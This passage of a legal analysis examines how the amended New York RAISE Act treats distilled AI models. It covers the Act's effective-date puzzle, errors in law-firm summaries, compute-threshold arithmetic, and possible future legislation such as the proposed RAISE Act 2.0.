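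The amending bill's timing provisions make the matter more awkward. In the New York State Senate's web version, Section 3 replaces the ninetieth day in the 2025 law with "January 1, 2027". Section 5 makes that change effective immediately, while the repeal of the old article and the new article itself take effect "on the same date and in the same manner" as the 2025 law. The drafters wrote this in early January, ten weeks before the ninetieth day, and the scheme works if the governor signs in time. The old law's start moves to 2027, and on that day the new article replaces the old one before anyone has had to obey the old one.

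Because she signed late, three readings are possible:

- The old article applied for eight days, and the new date then suspended it until its repeal in 2027.
- A new starting date cannot stop a law that has already started, so the old article, with its distillation clause, remains in force until 1 January 2027.
- The 2025 law had already taken effect in March, so the new article, which takes effect on "the same date", has been in force since Hochul signed it.

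The first reading is the most convincing because it gives effect to the date the legislature chose, while the other two would make section 3 pointless. Nothing in the amending bill backdates the change, so it doesn't erase the eight days. A later bill by Gounardes on minimum standards for safety frameworks also counts against the third reading, because the New York State Senate's text of that bill provides for the possibility that the new article, "as added by chapter 96 of the laws of 2026", has not yet taken effect.

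Cooley's account of the amendments gives the 2027 date and doesn't mention the interval. The interval probably had no practical consequences. A large developer that released a distilled model in New York during those days without a safety protocol may have broken the law, and repealing a law doesn't usually excuse earlier violations of it. But the attorney general would have faced the difficulties of proof described earlier in enforcing a provision that the legislature had already voted to abolish. The leading developers had also been subject to California's similar publication rules since 1 January.

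### What the law firms reported

Cooley and MultiState both state that the Act no longer covers distilled models. Loring's article is presented as an account of the amended Act, but it includes models made by knowledge distillation in the definition of a frontier model and has a separate section on the provision.

Loring made this mistake because the article came out on 2 January 2026, four days before A9449 appeared and six before S8828. Hochul and the sponsors had already announced the main changes, which were the $500 million revenue test, the lower fines and the new office. Loring inserted those into the signed text and assumed that the rest would stay. That was a reasonable way to brief clients at the time, and Loring was open about relying on amendments that the legislature had yet to enact. But the article will mislead anyone who reads it now as a guide to the final law. Eden combined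 the two versions in much the same way, as described earlier.

Loring described a law that never existed, and for some companies it would have been stricter than either the passed text or the amended Act. For example, a bank with $2 billion in annual revenue might spend $6 million on compute to distil one student from a qualifying teacher, having trained no other frontier model. Under the passed text, the student would be a frontier model, but the bank would have no duties because it had spent far less than $100 million. Under the amended Act, the student would not be a frontier model. On Loring's account, the bank would be covered because it passes the revenue test and has distilled a frontier model. This is why Loring advised companies that had distilled models such as GPT-4 or Claude to check their revenue.

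Cooley is right about the removal but less reliable about the original law. It says that law required yearly outside audits, protected employees who report risks, and defined a large developer partly by spending more than $5 million on a single model. These provisions come from earlier versions of the bill. The legislature removed the audits, the employee protections and that use of the $5 million figure before it passed the bill in June 2025, so the 2026 amendments could not have removed them. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* relied on safer sources, the approval memo and the two amending bills.

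### How the new definition works

The amended Act defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. The definition has no cost threshold, which closes the $99 million loophole that a reader of Zvi's post noticed.

The count of operations includes the original training run. It also takes in later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other "material modifications" that the developer makes to a "preceding foundation model". The computing used for distillation therefore still counts, but the relationship between the two models no longer matters. If a laboratory trains a model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations and then uses 6 × 10^24 more to train it on a larger model's answers, the total is 1.01 × 10^26, which is over the threshold because of the distillation.

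Most students are trained with far less compute than the threshold. The example student from the comparison of laws was trained from scratch with 3 × 10^24 operations, 3% of the threshold, on answers from a teacher trained with 3 × 10^26. To bring the student within the Act, the attorney general would need to add the teacher's training compute, perhaps by calling the teacher a "preceding foundation model" and distillation a material modification of it. That reading doesn't fit the wording well, because distillation leaves the teacher unchanged and produces a second model with its own weights.

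It is less clear whether the computing that a teacher uses to write its answers counts. Under the EU's guidelines, providers should count it, at least when the answers aren't public. New York's text doesn't mention it, but "shall include" leaves room for things that paragraph (b) doesn't list. Counting it would rarely change the result. The example student is 9.7 × 10^25 operations short of the threshold, and a teacher with a trillion active parameters would have to generate about 48 trillion tokens to make up the difference, nearly five times as much text as the student's entire training set. A developer would come close only if it discarded most of the answers.

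When a student model starts from an existing open model, the operations used to train the open model count toward the student's total, because the count covers the original run. For DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student, this would add the 3.5 × 10^24 operations used to train the Qwen model it started from, and the total would still be far below the threshold.

The result changes if the open model was itself trained with more than 10^26 operations. If a start-up takes an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and trains it briefly on a rival's answers, the product is a frontier model by any count that includes the original run. But the Act places its duties on a "frontier developer", a person who has trained or begun to train a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to meet the threshold. The start-up used very little computing, so the natural reading is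 that it isn't a frontier developer. The Act could also be read to treat the start-up as having used everything that paragraph (b) counts, including the original developer's run. Cooley evidently sees some risk here, since it advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether they fall within the Act.

Whether a small version of a laboratory's flagship is a frontier model under the present law depends on how the laboratory makes it. If engineers train new weights from scratch on the flagship's outputs, only the student's own operations count toward the threshold. If they prune the flagship and retrain what remains, the flagship's original training run counts too, so the small model is a frontier model, even though customers might not be able to tell the two products apart. The text the legislature passed would probably have covered both, provided the from-scratch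 student cost more than $5 million and was similar enough to its teacher.

| Small model | Operations that count | Frontier model? | Own transparency report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch on a flagship's answers | 3 × 10^24, its own | No | No |
| Built on an open model of 3.5 × 10^24 operations | Slightly more than 3.5 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Built by a start-up on an open model of 2 × 10^26 | Slightly more than 2 × 10^26 | Yes | Probably not, because the start-up did not use 10^26 itself |
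| Pruned from a flagship of 3 × 10^26 and retrained | More than 3 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes, if it is new or "substantially modified" |

The last column refers to a report that a frontier developer must publish when it deploys a new frontier model "or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The report gives the model's release date, languages, intended uses and similar details. A large frontier developer, defined as one that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue, must also include summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk.

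The argument that a student trained from scratch is a "substantially modified version" of its teacher is weak, because the student isn't a modified copy of anything and the whole article applies only to frontier models. The argument has some support when a laboratory sells a large model and a "mini" one under the same name, and the phrase doesn't expressly require the version to pass 10^26 on its own. The Act also leaves much of the decision to the laboratory, because it requires each large frontier developer to explain in its published framework how it determines when a model has changed enough to need a new report. A cautious company could include its distilled models in that rule, but it doesn't have to.

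### What the teacher's developer no longer has to consider

The passed text required large developers to test whether someone could use a frontier model to create another one in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. The amended Act has no such requirement, and its definition of catastrophic risk makes it hard to read one into it. The harm must come from an incident "involving a frontier model doing" one of several things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. A student model that gives this help but falls below the threshold isn't a frontier model. A laboratory could therefore write a complete safety framework for its flagship model without considering what capabilities distillation might pass to a student.

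The incident rules no longer cover copying by outsiders either. Unauthorised access now counts as a critical safety incident only if it involves a model's weights and results in death or bodily injury. A distillation campaign collects a model's answers without accessing its weights, so even one as large as the campaign Anthropic described in February 2026 would not by itself be reportable.

The amended Act also treats an unreleased teacher model differently. Under the passed text, a laboratory that used a giant model only internally, to train the small one it sold, may have been deploying the giant one. The amended Act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so the teacher needs no transparency report while it stays in-house. The student needs none because it is too small. A large frontier developer must send the new state office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic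 risk from internal use, normally every three months, but those summaries are exempt from public-records requests.

### How distilled models could return

The amended Act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services and authorises it to adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article". Cooley notes that California's law has no similar grant. The office's power is broad but probably doesn't extend to restoring the clause, since an agency interpreting a statutory definition can't add a new class of models to it. A rule that declared a student model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations to be a frontier model would contradict the statute, and a developer could easily challenge it.

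The office could take smaller steps, such as specifying whether the computation a teacher model uses to generate text counts towards the 10^26 operations, or what makes a modification "material". It can also consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", which it might use to ask large frontier developers which models they have distilled from their flagships. Because that question concerns how a frontier model is being used, it has a fair chance of fitting within the Act. The answers would give the state a list of in-house student models without imposing any duties for them, but would not cover a newcomer that has never trained a frontier model.

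From 1 January 2028 the office must also report every year to the governor and legislative leaders, and it can use the report to recommend changes to the Act. A proposal to cover distilled models would most naturally be made there, but the office may have little evidence to support one. The incident reports it receives will concern frontier models, so it would learn of an accident with a small student model only from the news or from a member of the public who mistakenly thought the accident was reportable. The annual report may also cover "any developments relevant to the purposes of this article", which is broad enough to include research on distillation.

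The legislature could act sooner. At the end of October 2026, Gounardes and Assembly member Jordan Wright introduced S10731, which they call the RAISE Act 2.0. It would apply to frontier model developers that have spent more than $1 billion on the models over three years, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). They would have to report quarterly on how much of their AI research is automated and submit to examination by state-licensed experts. A state office called DIGIT could limit the computing they use for training when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI* adds that the bill includes risk assessments every 90 days and fines of up to $1 million a day for a first violation.

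These provisions concern the largest companies and the speed of their research. The spending test moves the Act further from covering the low-cost rival that worried Bores in 2025, since DeepSeek's reported compute cost for V3 was less than 1% of $1 billion. The provisions might cover distillation indirectly. The quarterly reports would cover whether a company uses its models to help develop future ones faster, and a laboratory that has its flagship model write a student model's training data is arguably doing that. The power to limit computing could even encourage distillation, because a company with less computing available would have more reason to choose a method that needs less.

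The bill was in the Senate Rules Committee in early November. It belongs to the 2025–26 session, so unless it passes by the end of December, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January. Other bills would build on the new article, including the one on minimum framework standards and a state Senate bill on third-party verifiers. A sponsor could add a distillation test to any of them.

If legislators added only paragraph (b) to the new definition of a frontier model, the Act would again cover a large laboratory's small distilled models. It would still not cover a new company that had only made distilled models, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 computational operations. To cover that company, legislators would also have to rewrite the definition of a frontier developer. Even then, the attorney general could fine only developers with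 more than $500 million in revenue, and a company that gives its models away might never earn that much.
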